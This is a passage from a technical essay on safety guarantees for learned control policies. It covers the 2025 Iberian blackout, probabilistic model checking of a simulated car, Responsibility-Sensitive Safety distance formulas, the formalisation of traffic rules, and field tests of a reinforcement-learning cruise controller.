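Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. No learned policy was involved, but investigators have documented in detail how the grid failed, so one can compare the failure with the limits that Malik's filter and RL2Grid enforce.

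The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, concludes that the cause was cascading overvoltage. Generators disconnected because the voltage was too high, and their disconnection raised it further.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
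| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal drop out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:30 | Voltage on the peninsula reaches zero |

The last time comes from the Spanish government's inquiry, the Comité de análisis 28A, which traces the voltage problems to the preceding hours and weeks. Restoring supply took until the following afternoon.

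Long lines produce reactive power, and a lightly loaded line produces more than it consumes, which raises the voltage. In the half hour before the blackout, operators had to damp oscillations between Spain and the rest of Europe. Their measures worked but also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it was still within its permitted range. As generators then disconnected, line loading in parts of the grid fell further and the voltage rose again.

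A filter that watches only line loading would have taken much of this for an improvement. Malik's introduction mentions voltage limits among the constraints that matter, but the filter's formula does not include them. Neither do RL2Grid's two constraints. The one on load shedding would have registered a violation only once demand went unmet. Adding a voltage limit would close this particular requirement gap, though a controller that acts every five minutes could not have intervened in a collapse that took 33 seconds. (The stability theorems for frequency control would not have applied either, because they assume fixed voltages.)

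### What the rules required of generators

Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. Spain's Operating Procedure 7.4 required conventional power stations to keep their reactive power in line with a reference value at least 75 percent of the time. Some stations missed this target. According to ENTSO-E, missing it had no economic consequence, and the requirements did not specify how quickly a station had to react.

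This specification is much weaker than "always". A station could fail to follow the reference value for six hours every day and still comply, even if those were the hours when the grid most needed the station to follow it.

Most wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed proportional to their output and did not respond to voltage. When such a plant cut its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. EPRI (2025), a US research institute for the power industry, notes that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* reports that the authorities changed the procedure in June 2025 so that these plants could take part in voltage control.

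The grid operator had its own shunt reactors for lowering the voltage, but staff had to switch them by hand. They had disconnected some of them earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage dip. At 12:32, about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. pv magazine reports that operators also could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. A shield would have had to measure or estimate that gap to act on it.

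Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that its daily safety calculations assumed that every generator met its legal obligations. It concluded that some had disconnected when they should not have and that others had broken the voltage rules. This is a real-world model gap, because the calculation may have been correct for a grid of compliant generators, but some generators did not comply that day.

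The power companies disagree about who was at fault. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the head of their association blamed Red Eléctrica for running the grid with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (large rotating machines that help control voltage) and for not acting on earlier warnings. ENTSO-E found several interacting causes and assigned no liability. The dispute has reached the courts, as Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout* (2026) shows.

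A shield for such a grid needs a model of what generators may do. If the model assumes that they all follow the rules, the guarantee no longer holds once one of them doesn't. If it lets any number of them disconnect at any moment, the environment can always cause a blackout, so no winning region exists. A workable model would fall between these extremes, for instance by limiting how many generators may disconnect too early. The aircraft proofs similarly limited how an intruder could fly. Operators already plan for the failure of any single component, a standard called N-1 security, but a limit of one would not cover an event like that of 28 April, when generators at many sites disconnected within about 20 seconds.

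### Learned policies in control rooms

All the learned grid policies above ran in simulation. In 2025, Marchesini and colleagues wrote that human operators change the topology by hand, guided by what has worked before. In 2026, Malik still described the use of reinforcement learning controllers in real power systems as limited.

Marchesini and colleagues write that simulators need several improvements before such policies are ready for use. Real grids have hundreds or thousands of buses, while the largest grid in RL2Grid has 118 substations. RL2Grid's data are realistic but synthetic. Its tasks use random outages, whereas a test of N-1 security would have to try the loss of every component. The simulator disconnects a line after a fixed period of overload, which doesn't fully match how operators handle overloads. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that policies could work alongside operators,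 who would supervise them and give feedback. The operators could also reject proposed actions for reasons the shield's formulas don't cover, such as a rising voltage.

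## A car at traffic lights: the probability of breaking a rule

A shield built from a safety game guards against everything the environment might do, however unlikely. If engineers can estimate how likely each event is, they can instead use probabilistic model checking to calculate the probability that a policy breaks a rule. The monograph by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explains this method and includes a case study of a car crossing a small simulated city while a pedestrian wanders through it.

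### The rules of the simulated city

The city is a square grid of intersections with traffic lights. At a red light, the car can only stop. At a yellow light, it can stop or go straight, and at a green light, it can also turn. At each step, a red light turns green with probability 0.1, and a green light turns yellow with the same probability. The pedestrian moves at random, ignores the lights and takes one step for every two actions the car takes.

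Wongpiromsarn and colleagues consider three tasks, written here in simplified notation.

| In words | Formula |
|---|---|
| Reach the destination | ◇arrived |
| Until then, never let the pedestrian stand directly behind the car for two turns in a row, which would be long enough to read the number plate | ¬(behind ∧ ○behind) 𝒰 arrived |
| Until then, never speed near the pedestrian | ¬(near ∧ straight ∧ ○straight) 𝒰 arrived |

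"Near" means at most one space away, and "speeding" means going straight twice in a row. Because of the "until", a parked car doesn't satisfy any of these formulas.

The third formula follows the monograph's description of the rule rather than its printed formula, ¬◇((straight ∧ ○straight) ∧ near 𝒰 arrived), which puts the "until" inside the brackets. By the usual convention, 𝒰 binds more tightly than ∧, so the printed formula forbids speeding only if the pedestrian then stays within one space of the car until the car arrives. A car could speed past the pedestrian, leave them behind and still comply.

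No formula covers red lights, because the model removes the forbidden actions and so the car can't run one. The model also leaves out perception errors, such as a camera mistaking red for green. No formula prohibits hitting the pedestrian either. In the monograph's example of correct behaviour, the car is at the same intersection as the pedestrian and complies by turning right instead of going straight a second time.

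### Seeing only some of the lights

The car sees only the lights directly in front of it, so the model is a partially observable MDP, like the one behind the ACAS Xu table. The car can still estimate what it can't see using a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden parts of the state. For example, if it saw a red light five steps ago, the chance that the light hasn't changed since is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

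A policy without memory must treat two situations that look the same identically, even if the hidden lights differ. Memory helps, but the best policy may need an unlimited amount of it, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether any policy meets a given specification. Researchers therefore often look for a finite-state controller, a policy with a fixed number of memory states.

### From a policy to a probability

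Suppose the requirement is that the car breaks the speeding rule on at most 5 percent of trips. A model checker handles this in four steps:

1. Fix the policy. Once it determines the action in each state, only chance is left, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. (If the policy has memory, each state of the chain also includes the memory setting.)
2. Turn the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the run step by step. For the speeding rule it starts in "normal" and switches to "alert" when the car goes straight near the pedestrian. If the car then goes straight again, the automaton switches to "violated", and otherwise it returns to "normal".
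3. Combine the two. Each state of the combined chain, called the product, is a state of the city paired with a state of the automaton. This is necessary because the positions and lights alone do not reveal what the car did one step earlier.
4. Solve a system of linear equations. Let p(s) be the probability of ever reaching "violated" from state s. It is 1 if the violation has already happened and 0 if it can no longer happen. For every other state,

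p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) p(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving there.

A small example can be solved by hand. Suppose that a trip in progress is always in one of three states.

| State | Next state and its probability |
|---|---|
| Clear: the pedestrian is not near | clear 0.7, near 0.2, arrived 0.1 |
| Near: the pedestrian is near | clear 0.8, alert 0.2 |
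| Alert: the car has just gone straight near the pedestrian | clear 0.95, violated 0.05 |

Write c, n and a for the probability of a violation from each of the three. Arriving contributes nothing, so

c = 0.7c + 0.2n, n = 0.8c + 0.2a, a = 0.95c + 0.05.

The first equation gives n = 1.5c. Substituting the third into the second gives n = 0.99c + 0.01. Equating the two expressions for n gives 0.51c = 0.01, so c = 1/51, or about 2 percent. The policy therefore meets the 5 percent limit. To meet a 1 percent limit, it would have to go straight again on only about 2.5 percent of alerts instead of 5 percent.

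The equations give the probability of breaking a rule, whereas the certificates for random disturbances in the docking case give only an upper bound on such a probability.

Small risks add up over a long trip. If the car breaks a rule with probability 0.1 percent at each intersection, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation over 200 intersections is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. Keeping that chance below 1 percent requires a risk of about 0.005 percent per intersection.

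### How the car got its policy

The car's policy did not come from reinforcement learning. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues synthesised it, which means that a program computed it from the model and the formula. The method they describe does include a neural network, but the network learns by imitation:

1. The model checker Storm computes a policy for a car that can see everything.
2. Simulated runs of that policy, with the hidden information removed, serve as training examples for a recurrent network, a kind of neural network that has memory.
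3. Another program compresses the network's memory into a limited number of settings, which yields a finite-state controller.
4. A model checker computes the probability that the controller meets the specification. If it is too low, the checker also identifies the critical states. If the controller's choices there are close to random, the network needs more training examples. Otherwise, the controller gets more memory.

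The result applies to the controller, which only approximates the network, so the car has to run the controller.

| Grid | Task | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | Reach the destination | 2,916 | 51 s |
| 3 × 3 | Protect the number plate | 26,244 | 350 s |
| 3 × 3 | No speeding near the pedestrian | 26,244 | 475 s |
| 4 × 4 | Reach the destination | 708,588 | timed out |
| 4 × 4 | Either pedestrian rule | 6,377,292 | timed out |

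For each solved case, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues report an expected value (4.5 for the speeding rule) but not the probability of a violation. The study is therefore much better evidence of how much computation synthesis takes than of how often the car would break a rule. They also ran the policies in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, and show one path that breaks the speeding rule and one that keeps it.

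Adding one row and one column to the city multiplied the number of states by 243. This is called state explosion. Every independent light with three colours triples the number of states, so nine lights have 19,683 combinations and 16 lights have about 43 million. (The smallest model has only 2,916 states, too few for nine independent lights, so it must simplify them in some way.)

Factors other than the number of states also matter. In another test in the monograph, a robot had to cross a grid without hitting a moving obstacle, and could see only its immediate surroundings. In 17 hours, the same method produced a controller with a 97 percent probability of success on a grid with about 4 million states. An established solver, PRISM-POMDP, ran out of memory on a grid with 2,725 states.

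### Checking a policy after training

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) start with already trained reinforcement learning policies. These policies are stochastic, which means they give each action a probability and choose at random according to those probabilities.

The program starts at the initial state, runs the network there, and adds every next state the policy could reach to a Markov chain. It repeats this for each new state. Suppose the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. "Up" leads to state B with probability 0.2 and to C with 0.8, while "down" leads to C with 0.4 and to D with 0.6. The Markov chain moves to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, to C with 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, and to D with 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Storm computes the probability of breaking a rule from the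 finished chain.

As in Bak and Tran's aircraft analysis, the program only runs the network, so the network can be any size. The number of reachable states limits the method.

Gross and Spieker compared their results with those of an older, faster method, which assumes that the policy always takes its most likely action.

| Task | Probability computed | Most likely action only | Actual policy | States | Time |
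|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross a busy road | Reaching the other side | 0.70 | 0.70 | 496 | 11 s |
| Avoidance: dodge two moving obstacles | Collision within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 15,625 | 1,325 s |
| Crazy Climber: climb a wall under falling objects | Collision at any time | 0.00 | 1.00 | 40,960 | 1,313 s |

(The last two columns are for the actual policy.)

On Crazy Climber, the shortcut of following only the policy's most likely actions gives a collision probability of 0. The true probability is 1, because the policy occasionally chooses other actions, and these eventually cause a collision. This doesn't mean that the policy is reckless. In training it earned an average reward of 76, at one point per level climbed. With no time limit, any recurring risk leads to a collision sooner or later, as with the 200 intersections, so a property with a deadline would have been more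 informative.

Storm can also compute the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could achieve in an MDP. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses these bounds as a reference for policies written by language models. These bounds would also help the car's designers. If even the best policy breaks a rule on 3 percent of trips, retraining cannot meet a limit of 1 percent, so the designers would have to change the car, the route or the requirement.

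Gross and Spieker's method requires a memoryless policy and a finite number of states and actions. It doesn't directly apply to a policy that stores information about lights the car has passed, or to a model in which the car's position and speed vary continuously.

### Grouping continuous states

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) groups continuous states into regions. Within a region, the policy may brake with a probability of 0.6 in one state and 0.8 in another, so an optimisation program computes lower and upper bounds on each action's probability. These bounds are used to build an interval MDP, in which transitions have ranges of probabilities instead of exact values. Assuming the worst value in each range gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure. If the ranges are too wide to be useful, the method splits the regions.

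One of the tested policies controls a car behind another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The rear car starts 3 to 10 metres behind, at 26 to 32 metres per second, and can speed up or slow down by 1 metre per second squared. With the coarsest settings, the analysis took 29 minutes and gave an upper bound of 62 percent on the probability of a collision within seven steps. With the finest, it took 152 minutes and gave a bound of 3.1 percent. The policy was the same, so the difference comes only from the precision of the analysis. For a bouncing ball, a better choice of region shapes cut the bound from 63 percent to zero.

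The bound covers only seven steps, which matters more than these percentages suggest. A car that starts 3 metres behind the other at 32 metres per second closes the gap at 4 metres per second and needs 4²/2 = 8 metres to match the other car's speed. If the starting ranges include that combination, no policy can prevent a crash from that start, and the bound can be as low as 3.1 percent only because the seven steps end before the crash. Bacci and Parker could typically check at most seven steps of this problem within three hours. For a pendulum, they could check six, with a bound of 5.7 percent.

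### Counting failures in sampled runs

An engineer can also estimate the probability by running the policy many times. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence, by the same calculation that gave 0.3 percent for 1,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise that limit to about 0.16 percent.

The number of runs that sampling needs doesn't depend on the number of states, so sampling would work in the 4 × 4 city where synthesis timed out. But it takes about 60,000 runs without a failure to support a failure rate of one in 20,000.

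The result also holds only for the distribution of situations in the test. If the simulated pedestrian wanders at random but real pedestrians walk up to the car to hail it, the 3,000 runs don't bound the probability of breaking a rule on real streets. Model checking also depends on how well its model matches real streets, but it doesn't miss failures too rare to turn up in 3,000 runs.

Sampling is particularly useful for policies with memory. A recurrent network's memory is a list of continuous values, and tools that over-approximate it may include values that never occur in practice. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) instead run the policy to collect values that do occur, then estimate how often undesired behaviour follows, with a stated error and confidence.

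### When the probabilities are uncertain

All the exact results above require exact transition probabilities. In the traffic study, the model's designers chose 0.1 as the probability that the lights change. For a real city, someone would have to measure that probability.

In the three-state example, suppose that an engineer has watched about 60 steps of traffic and can say only that a pedestrian turns up with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, not exactly 0.2. If x is this probability (and the chance of staying clear adjusts to match), the equations give

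c = x / (10 + x),

so the probability of breaking the rule on a trip lies between 1.0 and 2.9 percent. With the single estimate of 0.2, the policy would just have passed a limit of 2 percent. With the range, it fails.

Interval MDPs are useful here too, but the ranges now come from limited data rather than from grouping states. Storm supports interval MDPs and partially observable models, as Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) show in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*.

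*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a finite set of models instead of ranges. The models share the same states, actions and observations but can differ in probabilities and rewards. For the car, one could represent rush hour, another the end of the school day and a third the middle of the night. The method resembles the one in the monograph, except that the recurrent network learns by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. A program extracts a finite-state controller from the network, finds the model in which that controller does worst, and adds that model to the training set. The cycle then repeats.

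Hudák and colleagues' controllers outperformed those from the best existing solvers on problems with large state spaces. The guarantee covers the worst model in the set, but it doesn't extend to conditions that were left out of the set, which could include traffic on the evening of a football match.

### Choosing the limit

Model checking can determine whether a policy's probability of failure stays below a limit, but people have to set that limit. Bacci and Parker define the problem with the acceptable probability of failure as an input, like the starting states. None of the studies described here asked stakeholders what that probability should be.

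The unit in which a violation rate is stated matters as much as the number. One violation in 51 trips may sound tolerable to a passenger, but it comes to about 14 violations a year for someone who makes two trips a day, and about 39 a day for an operator with 1,000 cars that each make two trips a day. A pedestrian who lives beside a busy intersection meets many of these cars and gains nothing from the trips. A limit per trip suits the passenger, but it doesn't limit the pedestrian's risk unless someone also limits the traffic.

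A stricter limit usually has a drawback, such as slower trips. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues show how to combine a limit on the probability of reaching a bad state with a limit on the expected cost of reaching the goal. By varying the two limits, an engineer could work out how much travel time each reduction in risk would add. Someone must still decide how much delay a reduction is worth, weighing the interests of passengers against those of pedestrians.

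They also argue that precise specifications would give regulators an objective way to assess autonomous vehicles, but that some road rules are ambiguous and rely on the judgement of human drivers. Traffic law, which the next case turns into formulas, prohibits speeding outright and doesn't set an acceptable rate either.

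## Car following and road rules: turning law into formulas

German traffic law, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and the UK Highway Code all include a rule that drivers should keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. People follow this rule without calculating anything, but a verifier needs the rule to specify how many metres are safe at a given speed, how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, and whether a driver breaks the rule when another vehicle cuts into the gap.

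Fault is also harder to define than it looks, because even a simple rule like blaming the rear driver in a rear-end collision has exceptions. If two cars are climbing a hill and the front one rolls back into the other, most people would blame the front driver. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, give this example in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS formalises five common-sense rules. Drivers should not run into the car ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on their right of way. They should be careful where they can't see far, and they must prevent an accident if they can do so without causing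 another.

### How many metres are safe

The first of these is based on what RSS defines as the reasonable worst case. Two cars drive in the same direction, the rear one at speed v and the front one at speed w. The front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops.

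- During the response time, the rear car covers vρ + ½aρ², and its speed rises to v + aρ.
- While braking, it covers another (v + aρ)²/(2b).
- The front car covers w²/(2B) before it stops.

The gap must be large enough for the rear car to stop behind the front one, so the safe distance is

d_safe = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) and the response time is 1 second. The rear car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared while responding, and can then brake at 4 or more. The front car brakes at 8 at most. The rear car covers 21 metres while responding, reaches 22 metres per second, and needs another 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

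Comparing only the stopping points works because the rear car brakes less sharply than the front one. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is always the slower of the two, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. If b were larger than B, the cars could touch partway through. For example, with b = 8 and B = 4, the formula gives 1.25 metres, but the rear car needs 7.5 metres. This matters in practice because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest choosing a larger b for robotic cars, which can brake more effectively than human drivers, so whoever sets the two values has to keep b below B.

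### A choice between safety and traffic flow

If the rear car can reliably brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the safe distance falls from 56.5 to about 36 metres. The table shows how such choices affect traffic when every car in a lane is 4.5 metres long, drives at 20 metres per second and keeps exactly the safe distance.

| Rear car brakes at least (m/s²) | Front car brakes at most (m/s²) | Safe distance | Cars per hour in the lane |
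|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 56.5 m | 1,180 |
| 6 | 8 | 36.3 m | 1,760 |
| 6 | 10 | 41.3 m | 1,570 |
| 4 | no limit | 81.5 m | 840 |

The last row gives the gap the rear car would need if the car ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a gap this large because traffic could not flow normally. The two-second gap that British learner drivers memorise is 40 metres at this speed, which is between the values in the first two rows.

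The shorter distances depend on assumptions that may be false. Suppose a car keeps the 36.3 metres calculated for strong brakes, but worn tyres limit its braking to 4 metres per second squared. In the worst case, it hits the stopped car ahead at almost 13 metres per second, or about 46 kilometres per hour. This is another model gap, and a proof that the policy always keeps d_safe would not reveal it.

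We can't calculate which row is right, because people in the two cars want a long gap and those queuing to join the road want a short one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the parameters, since these determine what each driver may assume about the others. They add that the values could differ between robotic and human drivers, and between dry, wet and icy roads.

### When the gap is too small

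A car can't guarantee □(gap ≥ d_safe), because another driver may cut in at any moment. RSS therefore regulates the response instead:

□(gap < d_safe → the car responds properly).

In a proper response, the car accelerates at no more than *a* during the response time, then brakes at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is unsafe.

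The proof that such a car never hits the one ahead is by induction. The car begins at a safe distance. At the moment the gap stops being safe, the car has just enough room to avoid a collision in the worst case, so a proper response ends either with a safe gap or with the car stopped behind the other. Either way, the next stretch of driving starts from a safe situation. The argument about the car and the stop line works the same way. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) carried out the car-following proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic. The proof rules out collisions in the direction of travel and also covers Python code derived from the verified model.

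In heavy traffic, the car can work out its proper response to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. This takes little computation, but it works only because the rules never require conflicting responses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a small change, such as also requiring a car to speed up whenever someone approaches fast from behind, could oblige it to accelerate and brake at once.

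The guarantee is only that the car won't cause an accident, so it can still be hit. For example, a car boxed in on a busy motorway can't avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) reports the criticism that RSS aims to keep the car free of blame instead of avoiding accidents altogether. The fifth rule partly answers this by requiring the car to prevent accidents that others would cause, if it safely can.

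RSS doesn't depend on how a policy makes its decisions. In Mobileye's 2017 design, reinforcement learning helps rank possible manoeuvres, and RSS limits which of them the car may carry out. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* promises that a car with any driving policy will never cause an accident if RSS is applied to it. This is true under RSS's definition of "cause", provided that the sensors are accurate and other vehicles behave within the chosen parameters. The company also expects such cars to be responsible for a thousandth as many accidents as human drivers. The 2017 paper sets a target of the same proportion, reducing deaths from one per million hours of driving to one per billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took that factor from the reliability of airbags and aircraft, not from data on self-driving cars.

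### Other road rules in temporal logic

Researchers have formalised many other rules, usually a few at a time. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set of formalised rules. Since then, researchers have added German rules for intersections, as *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) notes. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes a study that wrote three German overtaking rules in linear temporal logic and checked them with the theorem prover Isabelle. Formalising a whole rulebook would be a huge task. Sogokon and colleagues describe a similar project that formalised three short passages of the British Rules of the Air, which run to about 15,000 words.

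Much of the work is replacing words that people understand with conditions that a program can test. Under one of the German rules, when a driver moves left to overtake, "no following road user shall be endangered". The researchers who formalised it had to decide what "endangered" means. It could mean that the gap to the driver behind falls below d_safe, but then someone has to choose ρ, a, b and B for that driver too.

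Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has formalised German motorway rules, and Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, use three such rules to train a driving system. In simplified notation, they are:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | □(a car is ahead in the same lane ∧ it has not cut in within the last t_c seconds → gap ≥ safe distance) |
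| Obey a no-overtaking sign | □(the sign applies → the car is in the rightmost lane) |
| Don't drive faster than traffic to the left | □(the car is faster than a vehicle to its left → that vehicle is in congestion, slow-moving traffic or a queue) |

The first formula gives a driver t_c seconds to restore the gap after someone cuts in, and somebody also has to choose t_c. The second is stricter than a ban on overtaking, because a car alone in the left lane violates it. The third is too lenient. The rule in words lets a car pass a queue on the right only at a slightly higher speed, but the printed formula omits that condition, so a car could pass a stationary queue at 130 kilometres per hour and still comply. Huang and colleagues say that they simplified this rule, and a reader who knows the law can spot the omission.

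### Ranking rules that conflict

In Wongpiromsarn and colleagues' example from Singapore, a car can't keep a metre away from a badly parked vehicle without crossing a double white line. If the lane is 40 centimetres too narrow, the car has three options.

| Plan | Gap too small by | Crosses the line by | Gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze through | 0.4 m | 0 | yes |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0.4 m | yes |
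| Wait | 0 | 0 | no |

A common solution is a rulebook, which ranks the rules by importance. To compare two plans, the program finds the highest-ranked rule on which they differ and picks the plan that violates it less.

If keeping a safe gap ranks first, staying within the line second and making progress third, the car waits behind the parked vehicle, possibly for hours. If progress ranks second and the line third, it crosses the line. If the line ranks first, progress second and the gap third, it squeezes through. The ranking therefore has to include progress as well as the two traffic rules. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives preventing a crash priority over rules about lane lines and shoulders, as long as the manoeuvre doesn't cause another crash. Few people would object to that, but it is harder to say how long a car should wait before it may cross a line merely to get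 past a parked vehicle.

Huang and colleagues rank the safe distance first, the no-overtaking sign second and the rule about traffic to the left last. However, they train a separate model for each rule, and a planner that uses several of these models has to add up their weighted scores, which doesn't guarantee that higher-ranked rules take priority. If the planner loses 10 points for each metre it is short of the safe distance and 1 point for each second of passing on the right, it will drive a metre closer than the safe distance to avoid 11 seconds of passing on the right.

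The international rules for preventing collisions at sea require one of two converging ships to give way and the other to keep its course and speed. With three ships, one may have to keep its course for the second and change it for the third. Krasowski and Althoff (2024) consider only two ships at a time in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* because, as they point out, the rules don't specify how to resolve this conflict.

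### Getting a learned policy to comply

One way to make a policy follow the rules is to reward it for doing so. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) encodes parts of the UK Highway Code on speed, following distance and giving way. Its policy is a vision-language model that receives a camera image and controls the throttle and steering. The policy first learned by imitating expert drivers. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, in which it gained a point for each applicable rule its action would satisfy, lost a point for each violation, and was penalised for departing from the expert's action.

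On recorded data from the driving simulator CARLA, the share of rule checks that the policy passed rose from 92.9 to 97.6 percent, and it never failed the check on giving way in the samples tested. But the policy didn't drive in the test; the program only calculated where each action would take the car a moment later. The score also depends on a second vision-language model, which identifies what is in the picture. If that model misses a pedestrian, the rule about giving way doesn't apply and the policy isn't penalized.

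Dagda and colleagues also had to decide how to express the Highway Code in numbers. Their required distance is a normal stopping distance multiplied by the largest of several factors for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle type. If the factor is 2 for a wet road and 1.5 for fog, a car facing both must keep twice the normal distance, not the three times that multiplying the factors would give. The Highway Code doesn't specify which method is correct.

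A pass or fail also gives a learning algorithm little information about how narrowly the car kept or broke a rule. Huang and colleagues therefore use robustness, a number that signal temporal logic assigns to a trajectory. For the rule "always keep at least the safe distance", robustness is the smallest value of the gap minus the safe distance during the trip. A result of 5 means the car always had at least 5 metres to spare, and −3 means the gap was 3 metres too short at the worst moment.

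They use robustness to train a network that predicts how well the car will comply with the rules from any given state onwards. A conventional planner proposes two-second trajectories, discards those that are physically impossible or lead to a collision, and uses the network's prediction to help choose among the rest. The prediction is meant to help the planner anticipate violations before they become unavoidable. For example, a car that is halfway past a long truck when it detects a no-overtaking sign may have no legal option left, even though it has broken no rule so far.

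Huang and colleagues added no-overtaking signs to 100 scenarios from recordings of German motorways. In one comparison, a planner that checked only the current state began to avoid the left lane 50 metres before the sign, while the planner with the trained network began at about 70 metres. At 15 metres per second, the simulated car's starting speed, this gives it an extra 1.3 seconds. Some of the gain may come from the network receiving the position of signs up to 100 metres away, while the simpler planner reacts to them only from 50. Huang and colleagues compare predicted values on a map of the road and do not count violations, so we don't know how many the network would prevent.

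Like any reward, these methods do not guarantee compliance. Krasowski and Althoff instead let their policy, which steers a ship on the open sea, choose only from actions that a program has already verified. The program is a shield like those for power grids. It first computes every position that another ship could reach, given that ship's maximum speed and acceleration, and determines which of the formalised rules apply. It then searches for manoeuvres that comply with those rules, and the policy chooses from the results. If a collision becomes likely because the other ship fails to give way, an emergency controller takes over and makes a last-minute manoeuvre, which has priority over every other rule in the rulebook.

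In simulated encounters, the policy complied with all the formalised rules and never collided, both during and after training. Policies that were merely rewarded for compliance often broke the rules and sometimes collided, even after training. The guarantee assumes perfect measurements, no fixed obstacles and only one other ship. A city street has dozens of road users, many of whom can change direction much faster than a ship.

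### Reinforcement learning on a public highway

Policies trained by reinforcement learning have driven in real traffic without formal verification. In *From Sim to Real*, Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues (2024) describe a cruise controller they built to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which cars on a crowded road repeatedly brake and speed up for no visible reason. They trained it in a simulator that replayed 772 kilometres of driving on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The policy reads the car's own speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them, and outputs an acceleration, while a human driver steers.

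Before putting the policy on the road, the researchers added hand-written rules to control the car alongside it. They had noticed that at high speed the policy slowed down when the gap exceeded 150 metres, which had rarely happened late in training. On a real road, such gaps can appear when vehicles ahead change lanes, or when the radar loses the vehicle ahead on a sharp curve and reports a gap of 250 metres. As the gap grows beyond 120 metres, the software therefore gradually replaces the policy's output with a gentle acceleration. Other rules cap the speed at 35 metres per second and make the car brake if a collision is less than 6.5 seconds away.

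The last layer is a safety controller called FollowerStopper, which lowers the commanded speed when the gap falls below certain thresholds. Each threshold is a constant plus u²/(2k), where u is the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead and k is a braking rate. When both cars travel at the same speed, u is zero, so the thresholds are the same at 10 metres per second as at 30. The RSS distance, by contrast, grows with speed because it allows for the front car braking hard at any moment. Lichtlé and colleagues adjusted the constants so that FollowerStopper would override the policy less often.

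The related simulation study *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much such a difference can matter. Its failsafe brakes at 3 metres per second squared when an estimated time to collision drops to 6 seconds. If both cars drive at 20 metres per second, that happens at a gap of 22 metres. But if the front car then braked at 8 metres per second squared, the rear car would need a gap of almost 42 metres to avoid a collision, even with no delay. The researchers chose the numbers heuristically and note that the cars on the road had an additional safety layer.

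The checks before deployment were tests, carried out in stages:

1. The policy followed an erratically driven car in a robotics simulator.
2. A real car with the policy followed a virtual one, so that a failure would only produce a virtual collision.
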